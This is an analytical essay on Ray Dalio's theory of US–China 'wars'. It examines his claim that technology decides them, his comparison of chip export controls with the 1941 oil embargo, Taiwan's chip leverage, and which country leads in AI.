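# Ray Dalio on the US–China technology war and the race for AI leadership

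## The five types of wars and why Dalio thinks technology decides them

Ray Dalio is an American investor who founded Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund that bets on the direction of whole economies. He has visited China regularly since 1984 (Gordon, 2023, *Billionaire Ray Dalio thinks tech investors will have to choose*). In *Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order* (2021) and *How Countries Go Broke* (2025), he treats the rivalry between the United States and China as part of a general theory of how great powers rise and fall. In his view, the two countries are already fighting several kinds of "war" at once, most of them without shooting, and the technology war will probably decide the others.

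Dalio calls his theory the Big Cycle. In this theory, a country grows strong, uses its success to borrow and spend too much, and then weakens while its citizens quarrel and a rival catches up. *The Coming Great Conflict* lists five forces behind the pattern: debt and money, order and disorder within countries, order and disorder between them, acts of nature such as droughts and pandemics, and human innovation. The last of the cycle's six stages is breakdown. Dalio (2026) dates the previous breakdown from 1929 to 1945 and thinks another has begun. Technology is both a force in the cycle and something states fight over, and the second role is the one that matters for the "wars".

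### The five wars

In *Ray Dalio Commentary- The Changing World Order Ch. 7*, Dalio (2020) uses the word "war" broadly to mean a test of relative power, which can stay polite or turn deadly. He posted that chapter, "US-China Relationships and Wars", on LinkedIn in September 2020. The definitions below come from the 2021 book, in a chapter that he reprinted in February 2026.

1. Trade or economic wars are conflicts over tariffs, limits on imports and exports, and other ways of damaging a rival's economy. The American and Chinese tariffs that led up to the limited "Phase One" trade agreement of 2020 are an example.
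2. Technology wars concern which technologies countries share and which they guard for reasons of national security. In 2020 Washington was trying to shut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the apps TikTok and WeChat out of the American market.
3. Geopolitical wars are about territory and alliances, and the parties resolve them through negotiation and through open or tacit commitments. Taiwan is the main case. Dalio's account of it in June 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Ray Dalio just finished a 10-day trip to China*, has President Xi Jinping giving President Trump a veiled warning against selling arms to the island.
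4. Capital wars use financial tools, such as sanctions or limits on a rival's access to capital markets. In August 2023 the Biden administration moved to bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum computing and AI.
5. Military wars involve shooting and the deployment of forces. No shooting war between the two countries is under way. The nearest thing in recent years was the round of Chinese exercises that followed the visit of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, to Taipei in 2022.

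Dalio insists that the five types of war are "extensions of one bigger evolving conflict" and that it is a mistake to treat them separately, partly because they follow a sequence. Before an all-out war, he argues, rivals typically spend about a decade fighting the first four kinds and testing how far they can push each other. His model is the 1930s, which led up to the American oil embargo on Japan and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Once military fighting starts, both sides use trade, technology, money and alliances as weapons to the fullest extent they can.

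The wars also overlap long before that. *The U.S. and China are on 'the brink of an economic resources war'* (Kitco, 2023) quoted Dalio on a dispute over Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Washington had asked South Korea to keep its own chipmakers from selling more to China if Beijing banned Micron's products, which made a dispute about chips a test of the alliance as well. The 2023 investment ban also combines two types of war, since it uses financial restrictions to target technology.

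A ban on chip exports fits Dalio's definitions of a trade war and a technology war equally well. His claim that victory in one brings victory in the other is therefore partly true simply because the same act counts as part of both.

### From four wars to five

Dalio's list predates his books. On November 14, 2019, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations honored him at its annual gala in New York, where he said that a trade war, a technology war and a geopolitical war were under way and that a capital war was possible. Banjo (2019), in *Bridgewater's Ray Dalio Warns of Capital War Between U.S., China*, explained that the warning came as members of Congress were pressing American pension and investment funds to stop putting money into Chinese companies. Dalio named the same four wars on Fox in July 2020, as reported in Bloomberg's *Ray Dalio Warns of U.S.-China 'Capital War' That Would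 Hit Dollar*.

The September 2020 chapter brought the number to five by adding military war. Dalio said that in this chapter he was moving from facts toward "my uncertain conjectures". The 2021 book kept the five and added culture wars and "the wars with ourselves", according to New York Journal of Books' review of *Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order*. Bloomberg's *Ray Dalio Sees Enemy Within as He Ponders U.S.-China Clash* (2020) quoted him calling the war with ourselves the greatest of all, because a country has more control over its own strength than over anything a rival does. That ranking fits poorly with the idea that technology decides the outcome, unless technology is mostly a product of how well a country runs itself.

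The list has barely changed since then. Discussing the book in *Why Nations Succeed and Fail*, an episode of The Jordan Harbinger Show, Dalio listed the five types and said that trade and technology influence the geopolitical contest. Fortune (2022) reported that in November 2022 he described the United States and China as already at "war" over trade, technology, geopolitical influence and the economy. On February 14, 2026, after European and American leaders at the Munich Security Conference had declared the postwar order over, he reprinted the book's definitions under a headline that Fortune (2026) gives as "It's Official: The World Order Has Broken Down". By April he was grouping the clashes over trade, capital and technology with the fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran as a single "very classic world war", according to a news report that the blog The Greek Courier (2026) reposted.

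### How the claim about technology hardened

What did change was Dalio's confidence about technology. In the 2020 chapter he called the technology war much more serious than the trade war because its winner "will probably also win the economic and military wars". The reasoning around that sentence was largely commercial. The big technology sectors are the industries of the future, he wrote, and a country that combines more data with better AI and more computing power will make better decisions. (He went on to forecast which country would improve faster.)

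Three years later, Dalio dropped the "probably". In *The Risks of US-China Military War Have Declined* (2023), posted shortly before Xi met President Biden in San Francisco that November, he wrote that history shows whoever wins the contest over technology "will be the winner of the economic and geopolitical wars". He now referred to geopolitical war instead of military war, which fits an essay that put the risk of a military war at roughly 35% over ten years and described a contest that each side hopes to win without one. His reasoning was also new, as he now argued that technology decides the outcome through weapons.

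In the process Dalio describes, a state secretly develops a new technology, uses it to make a new type of weapon, and demonstrates the weapon to its opponent, which realizes that it cannot win and surrenders. He connects this with *The Art of War*, the ancient Chinese treatise attributed to Sun Tzu, and with the maxim "hide your strength, bide your time", which he associates with Deng Xiaoping. The idea is to build up quietly and reveal your strength only when it will make the other side submit. He made the point again in June 2026, writing that having power and showing it, without needing to use it, is very effective.

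Each step depends on a condition. The technology must stay secret until the lead is too large for the rival to close. The weapon must be decisive, not just better than the rival's. And the rival must be unable to hold out by copying the weapon, finding allies or threatening unbearable damage with the weapons it already has. Dalio sees the principle at work today in "chips and AI, quantum computing, and many other technologies", some of them unknown to the public. He does not describe the weapon that AI would produce or explain why a nuclear-armed state would surrender to it.

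Secrecy also makes the claim hard to check during the contest. Dalio responds by tracking each side's overall strength with his composite score, the Country Power Index, because he thinks the stronger side is more likely to win. That may well be a sensible way to bet, but the index does not isolate technology, and a country could rise in it for reasons unrelated to a secret weapon.

### The atomic bomb and Japan

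Dalio supports the stronger claim with one historical case, the atomic bomb and Japan's surrender in 1945. The case fits in part, since the United States built the bomb in secret, Japan had neither an equivalent nor a defense, and it announced its surrender six days after the second bomb fell. The third step fits less well, because the United States destroyed Hiroshima without first showing Japan the weapon and waiting for an answer, then destroyed Nagasaki three days later when no surrender came.

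Japan was also already losing. By the summer of 1945 it had lost most of its navy and merchant fleet, American forces had taken Okinawa, and American bombers had burned large parts of its cities. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on August 8, between the two atomic bombings, and historians still argue about how much that influenced Japan's decision to surrender. Dalio himself notes in the 2021 book that after the Battle of Midway in 1942, the shares of Allied countries rose almost without interruption until the end of the war, while Axis shares stayed flat or fell. Investors seem to have worked out who was winning about three years before Hiroshima. It is hard to argue that the bomb decided who won the Pacific war, though it may have decided when the war ended and on what terms.

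Another problem is that economic strength may decide who wins the technology war, rather than the reverse. The atomic bomb was enormously expensive, and the United States could pay for it in the middle of a world war because its economy was much larger than any other country's.

The years after the war are even stronger evidence against the claim. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine a clearer victory in a technology war, and if such victories bring geopolitical ones, this one should have done so in those four years. Instead the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Communists all but won the civil war in China. The Soviet Union responded to the demonstration of the bomb by building its own, with help from spies inside the American project. The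 United States had kept its work secret from Japan, which was nearly beaten, but failed to keep it secret from its next serious rival.

The Cold War then lasted another four decades, and Dalio says the United States won it by outspending the Soviet Union. In the same chapter he writes that the ability to withstand pain matters more in war than the ability to inflict it. His June 2026 essay relies on a similar idea when he reports that Asian leaders see the American public's unwillingness to endure the discomforts of war as a weakness. Technology can matter a great deal without deciding a war. Dalio's evidence would support the more modest claim that a technological lead adds to the advantage of a country that is already rich and able to endure a war.

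### The prisoner's dilemma and the problem of proof

Dalio thinks both countries would do better by cooperating, and he uses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory to explain why they race anyway. In his example from the 2020 chapter, each of two parties can cooperate with the other or kill it, and neither is sure what the other will do. Cooperating is best for both, but survival matters most, so the logical move for each is to strike first. In 2023 he added that the strike should ideally be secret.

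Dalio gives no numbers for the story. The table shows the textbook version, in which each country either holds back or secretly develops a decisive weapon. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American rank first.

| | China holds back | China builds in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US builds in secret** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by building whether China holds back (4 rather than 3) or builds (2 rather than 1). The same is true for China, so both build and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

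Dalio's wording, however, describes a slightly different game. In the textbook dilemma, building is the better choice whatever each side expects the other to do. Dalio's parties strike out of fear, because neither can be sure that the other will hold back. That is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which shared restraint is the best outcome for each side and only distrust prevents it. Suppose, this time using real payoffs, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, building alone 3, both building 2, and being caught unarmed 1. A country then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above one half. If being caught unarmed means catastrophic defeat, worth −10 instead of 1, that chance has to exceed 12 in 13, or about 92%. This is a fair reading of Dalio's remark that two powers able to destroy each other need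 "extremely high trust".

To avoid such a war, Dalio wrote in 2023, the two sides need processes for proving to each other that they are not secretly developing a way to win. Such proof is enough in the assurance game, because a country that knows its rival is holding back wants to hold back too. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, it makes building alone more tempting, so inspection helps only if it catches a cheater early enough for the other side to respond, which cuts the payoff from cheating from 4 to 2.

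Which game the two countries are playing depends on how much there is to gain by winning alone. If the winner of the technology war also wins the economic and geopolitical wars, as Dalio argues, then winning alone is worth an enormous amount, and the situation moves toward the version of the game in which proof by itself fails. His argument about technology therefore conflicts with his remedy, which can do less the more the other wars depend on technology.

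Dalio's second way to support peace is for each side to depend on the other for benefits it could not bear to lose. But he says both countries are giving up that dependence as they shift toward making essential goods at home. He also advises a power in relative decline to fight early and a rising one to wait, which makes peace harder because the declining power has a reason to distrust any arrangement that gives its rival time. He adds that rivals very rarely manage the dilemma well, and that power prevails over agreements when they conflict.

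Dalio does not explain in the 2023 essay what the proof would be. He names AI as part of the contest, but a limited search found no proposal from him to apply the idea to an agreement on AI between the two countries. His closest appeals were more general. In 2023, Kitco reported, he urged Washington and Beijing to agree on rules that would contain a war if one broke out. In April 2026, he called on the elites of both countries to "rise above ourselves", as Zuo and Ren wrote in *Ray Dalio says US-China ties are critical*.

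Others have worked on the version Dalio leaves open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips, which inspectors can physically count. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* cautions that AI is much harder to verify than missiles and warheads, which have signatures the other side can detect. People also disagree about whether to try. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the current US–China dialogue on AI risk to aim at agreements that constrain both countries, while a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, objects that this would treat the dialogue like an arms control negotiation.

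## Chip export controls, Taiwan and the comparison with oil

Most US actions in the technology war since 2022 concern chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them with machines that only a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms can build. Washington can therefore cut off a buyer by regulating a handful of companies.

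### What the United States restricted

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, began requiring a license to sell China any chip that combines high computing speed with very fast links to other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, as well as equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese plants make such chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links. On October 17, 2023, the bureau dropped the test of link speed and set limits on processing power instead, so the A800 also needed a license.

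Since then, the United States has both tightened and loosened the controls. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It later let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200, provided the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Officials approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

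In July 2026, after H200 exports to China had been approved, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that they had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). A month later, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Beijing was admitting H200s only under its own case-by-case licenses, and most of each Chinese buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

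In November both routes narrowed. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it would stop selling the H200 in China, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The day before the announcement, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries' data centers (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). The rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export and gives companies until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut the access. It also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil (Political Wire, *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports*, 2026).

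### Dalio's argument and the embargo of 1941

Dalio made his argument about chips in the September 2020 chapter, two years before the first of these rules. He started from China's dependence on imported technology, most obviously on advanced chips from Taiwan. He called that dependence "a great weapon for the United States", because Washington can influence TSMC as well as its own companies. But he wrote that if the United States cut off China's access to essential technologies, the risk of war would greatly increase.

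Dalio was already using Japan as his precedent. He called the American cutoff of its oil "a short leading indicator of the military war that followed" and listed Taiwanese semiconductors among the imports Washington might deny to China. He thought neither side had yet gone that far, although an American rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC took effect the same month.

Dalio made the comparison again in October 2023, about two weeks before the second round of controls. "Chips is like oil back then," he told an audience at the Greenwich Economic Forum, and he called the issue very delicate. In late November he repeated the line in Abu Dhabi, where Gordon heard him add that sanctions past a certain point would devastate the world economy.

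Pringle (2023), in *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*, reported the Greenwich remarks and dated the end of American exports, the freezing of Japanese assets and the end of negotiations to 1940, but most of this happened in 1941. In 1940 the United States restricted aviation fuel and scrap metal, while exports of ordinary oil continued for another year. In July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on July 26, with Executive Order 8832, and his administration revoked the licenses for oil exports on August 1. Japan could still apply to buy some lower grades of fuel, but American officials never released the frozen money to pay for them. Talks continued until late November, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, a little over four months after the oil exports stopped.

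### How far chips resemble oil

Japan had been buying about 80% of its oil from the United States and produced less than a tenth of what it used. At the end of July 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the oil stocks would last two years, or eighteen months if war came. Each month of delay left the fleet weaker, so the embargo limited how long Japan could wait to act.

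A chip ban sets no such deadline, because chips are not used up the way oil is, and a processor delivered in 2022 still works. A ban slows the growth of a country's computing power and widens the gap with its rival. That is a real loss in a race, but the Chinese army would not stop moving for lack of H200s. Dalio's advice that a declining power should fight early and a rising one should wait also suggests that China is under less pressure to fight than Japan, which was weakening in 1941. If China is on its way to making its own chips, as he believes, it has reason to wait.

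Japan also had few substitutes for oil, and its program to make fuel from coal never produced much. Chinese companies, by contrast, can use larger numbers of weaker chips, write more efficient software, or rent processors in Southeast Asia, with few obstacles to renting until November 2026.

They can also smuggle chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays the research firm SemiAnalysis's claim, based on its own data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, counting servers and cooling, that would be about a million chips, more than Washington approved for sale in those six months of 2026. By contrast, nobody could have smuggled enough oil to supply a navy past the American government in 1941.

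In 2026 Beijing limited purchases of chips that Washington was willing to sell, presumably to protect the market for Chinese chips. China was therefore not desperate for American chips in the way Japan was for American oil, which no Japanese government was turning away.

The biggest difference may be that invading Taiwan would not secure a supply of chips in the way that conquest could secure oil. Japan took the oil it needed from the Dutch East Indies early in 1942. TSMC's factories, however, depend on foreign machines, materials and software that would stop arriving after an invasion. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable.

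The comparison holds only in general terms. In both cases a stronger economy uses its control of something essential against a rival that regards the act as hostile, and allies help cut off other sources of supply, as Britain and the Dutch did in 1941 and the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023. Dalio is right that this poisons relations, but chip controls do not necessarily take effect as quickly as the oil embargo did in 1941.

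### The case for the controls

People who defend the controls mostly accept Dalio's premise that technology will decide a great deal, but draw the opposite lesson from it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the change in policy in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

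Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a fuller version in a January 2025 essay. He expected that building AI that outperforms people at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could get them, two powers would have such systems; otherwise the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a while, and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had built a good model with some tens of thousands of chips, but in his view this did not mean the controls had failed. He thought a million chips would be hard to smuggle.

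Amodei has a commercial interest in export controls, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, but his argument deserves an answer on its merits. If winning the technology war means winning the others, giving up the best available weapon to reduce the risk of a shooting war could be a terrible mistake. Dalio wrote in 2020 that he did not know whether the American reasons were good, and his warning about escalation does not settle the matter. The SemiAnalysis estimate weakens Amodei's case because, if it is right, smuggling has already reached about the scale that was supposed to be impractical.

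### Dalio's own odds of war

A "step up in war risks" is hard to disprove, because the risk could have risen even though four years have passed without a war. But Dalio publishes estimates of the risk, which give some idea of whether he thought it changed with the export controls.

Dalio's 2021 book put the chance of a hot war within ten years at 35% and named Taiwan as the likely place, according to a summary by Shortform, a publisher of book guides. In April 2023, six months after the first export controls, he wrote that the two countries were on the brink of war, which he defined as "a sanctions war and/or military war" (quoted in The Daily Wire). He expected brinkmanship to get worse over the next 18 months. By November he thought that the danger had peaked in March and that both governments had been pulling back since June. He then put the chance at a "very rough" 35% over ten years.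 His latest estimate is from a post of April 7, 2026, which Krasnova summarized.

| Date | Dalio's estimate | American chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35% for a hot war within ten years | No broad controls yet |
| October 2023 | About 50% for a world war that includes the major powers | Second round days away |
| November 2023 | About 35% for a US–China military war within ten years | Second round just issued |
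| April 2026 | 30–40% for a US–China war over Taiwan within five years | H200 sales allowed |

The 50% figure does not belong in the same series because it covers a broader event. Fortune (2023) took it from a post about the war between Israel and Hamas. The other three figures are roughly comparable. Dalio gave the same number before and after the two rounds of chip controls. He never gave a figure for March 2023, so the risk he saw may have risen and then fallen, but it was falling in the weeks when Washington extended the ban.

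Dalio's estimate of the annual risk of war then roughly doubled. A 35% chance over ten years works out at about 4% a year, and a 35% chance over five years, the middle of his 2026 range, at about 8%. The period ended with Washington letting Nvidia sell China a stronger chip than any it had banned in 2022. Other things drove the estimates, above all Taiwan and the war with Iran, but if chip controls were a main cause of war risk, one would expect some trace of them in Dalio's numbers.

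The 2026 estimate of a 30–40% chance of war between the United States and China is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote ten weeks later. In June he called it "inconceivable" that the American public would support a military response to Chinese pressure on Taiwan. Such a war requires the United States to fight, so anyone who believes the public would not support a military response should put the odds well below 30–40%.

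### Cheap chips and the date for self-sufficiency

Dalio had a stronger case about how China would react. In November 2022, a month after the first controls, he wrote that the possibility of war was leading Chinese leaders "to prioritize self-sufficiency over cost-efficiency" (Fortune). In January 2025, on the All-In podcast, he predicted that China would compete with "very inexpensive chips embedded into manufactured goods" such as robots. Those chips would be slightly inferior to American ones but cost much less, Fortune (2025) reported. The model is Chinese electric cars, which beat foreign rivals through scale and low prices.

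This forecast is plausible for one part of the industry. A robot arm or a washing machine can run on an older type of chip, which the American controls mostly don't restrict. Leading AI models can't be trained economically on such chips, so success with cheap chips is weak evidence that China can replace Nvidia.

Dalio made a bolder claim in June 2026, writing that China has a plan to be self-sufficient in chip production while the rest of the world still depends on Taiwan. The version he posted on LinkedIn on June 18, which is preserved in TRANSCEND's *The Tribute System*, gives the date as late 2027, and Lichtenberg repeated that date. The version in Dalio's Substack newsletter gives late 2028. He cites no source for either date and does not say whether "self-sufficient" means enough chips of any kind or chips as good as TSMC's.

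The second meaning is much harder to achieve. The finest chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing circuits with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and it is not allowed to ship them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants to keep the controls, projected the same month that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He expected the gap to widen because Nvidia was improving faster.

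By August 2026 Chinese chips dominated China's market, as James reported. This shows real progress in output, but it is weaker evidence of quality because the US and Chinese governments were keeping Nvidia, the main competitor, out. When Chinese companies had a choice, they rented Nvidia processors abroad and, if SemiAnalysis is right, smuggled very large numbers of them into China. Those choices are more telling, and they suggest that Huawei's chips were worse or harder to get.

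In September 2020 Dalio expected China to be technologically "much more independent" and in a much stronger position than the United States in five to ten years. He looks right so far about independence. China does not yet have a much stronger position in advanced chips, but the forecast period runs until 2030.

### China's own export controls

In the 2020 chapter, Dalio named rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, engines and weapons, as something China could withhold, though he thought the United States relied on far fewer essential goods from China than China did from the United States. But in April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within weeks carmakers were stopping production lines. When the US government allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision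 to the agreement on magnets.

The oil comparison fails again here, in a way that probably makes war less likely. Japan had no embargo of its own to lift in exchange for American oil, whereas China could impose one that quickly hurt American factories and then bargain to lift it.

China is also preparing to control exports of its own AI. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until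 a final list takes effect.

The United States now counts renting a chip over the internet as an export, whereas China's draft rule covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not remote access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Each rule serves its government's interests, since the United States wants to stop Chinese companies from using its chips and China wants foreigners to keep using its models.

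### Taiwan as China's lever

In 2020 Dalio described TSMC as an American weapon against China, but by June 2026 he thought China could use the same factories against the United States. In *The Tribute System*, he calls chips the most important economic asset, "more important than oil", and says the world depends on Taiwan for them. He argues that American share prices depend on AI, and writes: "AI is everything, and AI without Taiwan is nothing." In his view, China would not have to stop any ships. A threat to blockade chips, which "only needs to be implied", would frighten investors, and a president who fears a crash would give way on something Beijing wants, such as canceling an arms sale to Taiwan. On the podcast The Diary of a CEO, he said that blocking the exports for just five days would crash the world's stock markets.

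Thornhill (2026) wrote in *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom* that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, and that even chips made in America go to Taiwan for packaging, the delicate last step. Companies have announced more than $500 billion of investment in American chip production, but that will take years to make a difference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chipmaking capacity would be "an economic apocalypse".

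Whether China can exploit this depends on how much a blockade would hurt China itself. Its electronics factories also use Taiwanese chips, and its economy depends on exports to the countries a blockade would harm. The Taiwanese call this deterrent their "silicon shield". Thornhill points out that American controls may have weakened it, because a China that cannot buy the best chips has less to lose when nobody else can buy them either. This supports Dalio's view that the controls are dangerous better than the oil comparison does, because the controls would raise the risk by making a blockade less harmful to China, even if China were not as desperate as Japan was in 1941.

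It also makes the disputed date important. Dalio considers 2028 the most dangerous year for a war over Taiwan. The island elects a president that January, and Xi may begin a new term that year. If China really could do without foreign chips by late 2027, it could threaten the chip supply in 2028 with little harm to itself, but if the date is late 2028 or 2030, it would be threatening its own supply too.

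The weakest step is the idea that a hint would be enough. In April 2026 traders on Polymarket, a betting site, put the chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 at 20%, and American intelligence agencies said Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade that year. Thornhill judged that share prices did not reflect the danger at all. Investors had lived with hints for years and kept buying AI stocks. To make them sell, Beijing might have to hold up cargoes for something like Dalio's five days, which would risk the open confrontation the hint was meant to avoid.

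## Which country Dalio thinks is ahead in AI

Since 2020 Dalio has credited the United States with inventing the best AI, and China with making technology cheaply and putting it to use. He has barely changed that assessment, but he no longer expects China to pull far ahead. By 2025 he expected neither country to dominate.

### Dalio's assessments from 2020 to 2026

In the September 2020 chapter, Dalio judged that the United States had greater technological ability overall and led in advanced AI, but was losing its lead. He thought China was ahead in 5G phone networks and in parts of the contest over AI and quantum computing. As a rough gauge, he compared the stock market value of the two countries' technology companies. The American companies were worth about twice as much, but China's share was growing faster.

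In April 2023, after 13 days in China, Dalio wrote that the country's leaders were "worried about losing the technology race". Prakash (2023), in *Billionaire Ray Dalio just spent 13 days in China and has advice*, connected the worry with ChatGPT, then five months old. The leaders' worry fit poorly with Dalio's own expectation that China would advance faster.

Dalio discussed the question again on the All-In podcast in January 2025, just after DeepSeek had shaken stock markets with a cheap model that rivaled American ones. He said the Chinese were "a bit behind in the chips" but ahead in applications, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. He added that winning the AI war mattered more than profits because neither country could risk losing it.

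The next month, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Dalio whether one country would end up completely dominant. Dalio did not think so, and he says in The Singju Post's *America's Hidden Civil War* (2025) that the United States will design the better chips while China makes goods cheaply and leads in robotics. He attributes American strength to about three million unusually inventive people, roughly half of them foreigners, and to the universities, courts and capital markets that attract them. Rogelberg (2025), in *Billionaire investor Ray Dalio warns the U.S. won't 'be competitive in manufacturing'*, summed this up in March as American brains and Chinese brawn.

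Dalio's June 2025 book repeated the division. On June 3, 2026, he told a Forbes conference in New York that China regards AI as a utility, "like electricity and running water", that everyone should have and that need not be profitable. Saacks (2026) reported in *Billionaire investor Ray Dalio breaks down how China's philosophy on AI differs* that Dalio said China's export earnings pay for this.

| Area | Leader, in Dalio's view | What he said |
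|---|---|---|
| Best chips | United States | China is "close behind" (2025) |
| Cheap production | China | It has about a third of world manufacturing (2025) |
| Models | United States | It is ahead in "advanced AI development" (2020) |
| Deployment | China | It is ahead in "deploying AI" (2025) |
| Robotics | China | It is ahead in connecting AI to machines (2025) |
| Talent | United States for invention, China for numbers | China has 20 of the 40 best computer science programs (2025) |

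Dalio's answer to Carlson creates a problem for his larger theory. If different countries stay ahead in different parts of AI and nobody wins, the technology war can't decide the other wars, at least not through AI.

### The gap in models and the six-month rule

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical review of the field, reported in April 2026 that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead on Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. Top scores there are around 1,500, so the lead was about 40 points. By the site's scoring formula, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This gap is small, but Arena measures what people like in ordinary conversation, and models can differ more on long or difficult tasks.

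In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reported a larger gap.

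These results are compatible. Raschka used scores that combine many kinds of task, whereas Epoch looked only at cybersecurity. Epoch also published its estimate before Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November. Both compared open models with closed ones, which only roughly compares China with the United States, since some Chinese models are closed too.

Both figures seem to fit a rule from Dalio's 2025 book. In *Ray Dalio on AI*, an excerpt from the book, Dalio (2025) argues that intellectual property protections mostly fail and that good ideas companies show openly "will be replicated in about six months". He makes an exception for deep secrets such as the atomic bomb. That is an odd example, because Soviet spies learned a lot about the bomb.

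A three-month gap in scores means only that Moonshot released a model about three months after an American company released one with a similar score, not that Moonshot copied anything in three months. Moonshot could have reached that score by copying, inventing its own methods, getting more computing power or training specifically for the tests. The release date is also a poor point to start counting from, because a lab may have had its model for months by then. American labs usually show what a model can do without publishing how they trained it, so a rival may learn only that something is possible.

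Some direct copying does happen. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic competes with all three companies, but its accusation is specific, and distillation is a well-known technique.

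A better test of the rule is to follow a single idea from one company to another, and the rule works well for reasoning models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

It fails for machines that are hard to build. Chipmakers began mass production with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019, and seven years later no other company sells one, although several governments and companies would pay enormous sums for an alternative. Rare-earth magnets are an even better counterexample. General Motors helped invent the strongest kind in the 1980s, and Americans have known how to make them ever since. But American carmakers still depended on Chinese magnets in 2025 because the United States lacked the factories and suppliers.

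Dalio's rule roughly holds for methods of building AI models but not for the hardware that runs them, which helps explain why China could nearly catch up in models while remaining further behind in chips. A lead in models is therefore a weak basis for winning the other wars, unless an advantage of a few months turns out to be decisive.

### Deployment and robotics

Dalio offers no measure of deployment, and the available ones differ. China's official internet agency, CNNIC, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or about 43% of the population. A regular survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of working-age Americans had used it by August 2025. Microsoft's researchers, who rely largely on the company's own usage data, estimated that about 28% of working-age people in the United States and 16% in China were using AI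 in late 2025. Microsoft has much less data on the use of Chinese apps, so its figure for China is probably too low.

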